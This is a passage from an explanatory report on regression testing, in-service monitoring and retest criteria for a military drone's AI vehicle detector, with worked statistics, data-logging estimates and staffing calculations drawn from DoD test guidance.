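Changes outside the model matter too. For example, new camera software that sharpens the picture alters every input the detector receives. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* warns that one software update could cause cascading failures in tightly linked networks of sensors and weapons.

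### Comparing two versions

Suppose the developer adds images of vehicles in fields and retrains the detector. The new version finds 405 of the 450 vehicles before the road edit and 385 after it, a loss of 20. Some months later, an update for winter conditions arrives with the same accuracy. The team can check it in four steps:

1. Run both versions on a fixed set of cases, including the edited images and every failure from earlier trials, and count the answers that change. Keep the tool's settings the same.
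2. Measure normal variation. Run the explanation tool twice on the same model, since random masks alter its maps. Then ask the developer to train about ten copies of the old version from different random starting weights.
3. Compare the update with those copies on the loss after the road edit, the share of the highlighted area that lies on the vehicle, and the accuracy of fresh probes.
4. Compare any difference with the mission's requirement, and repeat field trials in the conditions where it could change a decision.

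If the ten copies lose 20 detections on average, with a standard deviation of 8, another copy would fall within

20 ± 2.26 × 8 × √(1 + 1/10) ≈ 20 ± 19

about 95% of the time. The factor of 2.26 allows for having only ten copies. The winter update loses 45 detections, which is outside this range, so the new training data or settings probably increased its dependence on roads. It still finds 360 vehicles after the edit, which falls between the team's limits of 334 and 364, so the team needs more images and perhaps another set of matched flights.

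A result within the normal range may still be unsafe. If the standard deviation were 30, a loss of 80 would be unremarkable, but it would leave only 325 detections, below the lower limit. The army fields one copy, so it needs to know whether that copy is good enough.

Training ten copies may cost too much for a large model. With three copies and the same standard deviation, the range would be about twice as wide, so the team would miss more real changes. The team can check the effect of compression without training any copies. Compressing the same file twice with the same settings normally gives the same result, so the team can attribute changed answers to the compression.

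Forty checks at the 5% level would flag about two differences per update by chance, so the team should repeat any flagged check on fresh images. The fixed cases also become less useful as developers learn to pass them. The CDAO slides advise testers to save data for future use. A reserve of 3,000 images lasts six updates if each update uses 500.

The manual tells test agencies to automate as much regression testing as possible, to check that updates haven't broken anything. The CDAO slides describe linking test tools to a registry of model versions, so that software can run the test plan and record the results. A GAO report recommended that the department's test policies require iterative testing and involve testers in acquisition strategies. The department agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

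### Monitoring in service and deciding when to retest

An unchanged model may still need retesting when conditions change. Under the Department of Defense manual, the programme manager must set criteria that trigger further operational testing after fielding. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan and list the measures that need re-evaluation because of new sensors, new data or a changing threat. Kapusta and colleagues would also reassess a system at regular intervals and whenever an unexpected risk appears.

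The manual gives no numerical triggers for retesting, but internal evidence can suggest them. Version 2.1 detects 90% of vehicles on roads and 68% of those off roads, so its overall detection rate falls below 80% when fewer than about 55% of vehicles are on roads. The drone can't count the vehicles it misses, but it can record how often a road is in view. If roads are in view much less often in a new area, the army has reason to retest before it sees a failure.

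A log of the detector's reports omits the vehicles it missed, so someone has to check images that produced no report. If 2% of those images contain a missed vehicle, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one such image. The sample should come from many flights.

Field hardware limits what the drone can record. The figures below are calculated for a colour camera that takes 30 images of 640 by 480 pixels a second.

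| What the drone records | Approximate data per hour |
|---|---|
| Version, time, position, output and confidence for every image (200 bytes each) | 22 megabytes |
| One compressed image a second (50 kilobytes each) | 180 megabytes |
| Every image, uncompressed | 100 gigabytes |
| Five million activations for every image | 2.2 terabytes |

The data in the first two rows would fit on an ordinary memory card, and analysts could recompute activations from the saved images. Because image compression may change the detector's output, the drone should also keep a few uncompressed images around each report. D-RISE is too slow to run on every image in flight, but a probe that uses 512 activations needs only 512 multiplications per image. The drone might therefore run a probe that indicates whether a road is in view.

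Monitoring also uses computing power, may slow the system and adds software that itself needs testing, according to the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems.

DOT&E's plans may make such recording easier to obtain. In its March 2026 report, the office said it would work with industry and programmes to "embed diagnostics into software-centric capabilities" to find operational deficiencies early. It also wants to use data from the operational use of early software releases. DOT&E doesn't mention activations or explanations when it describes the diagnostics, and ordinary error logs would meet the description. A team that wants more should specify in the contract exactly which signals to record.

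When monitoring reveals a serious problem, the quickest remedy may be to reinstall an earlier version. The manual tells test agencies to support this option, along with automatic alerts and ways to disengage the system. But reinstalling the earlier version also brings back its weaknesses, and it may never have been tested with the drone's current camera. The team should keep each old version with its test record and rerun the fixed test cases before relying on one.

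Test plans for weapons with autonomous functions must also satisfy the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) where it applies. An update to the directive was pending in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, so teams should check which version is in force.

### The people this takes

The Department of Defense manual requires the group that plans the tests to include experts in AI, learning models and data. The repeated work also needs a software engineer to maintain the automated tests and logs, a statistician to set the limits, and experienced operators to judge which differences matter.

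Better tools reduce the need for specialists but don't remove it. The CDAO slides set a goal of helping testers without machine learning expertise reach "an ~80-90% solution". With such tools, these testers could probably rerun fixed cases themselves, but they would probably still need a specialist to determine why a probe's accuracy dropped, or whether a map changed because of the model or the masks.

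Suppose each update takes a specialist five working days and the developer releases one a month. That is 60 days a year for one system, so a specialist with 200 working days a year can support three systems and have 20 days left for investigating failures. Ten such systems would need at least three specialists. Field trials after even a few of the updates would also need range staff and flight crews.

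DOT&E calls for advanced training and for partnerships with universities, national laboratories and industry to fill gaps in the test workforce. Outside experts could fill some of them quickly, but a supplier's engineers shouldn't be the only people able to interpret evidence about their own model. If the programme can't find enough independent staff, it could accept fewer updates. If the developer released a new version every month and each took six weeks to test, every test report would describe a version that the developer had already replaced.
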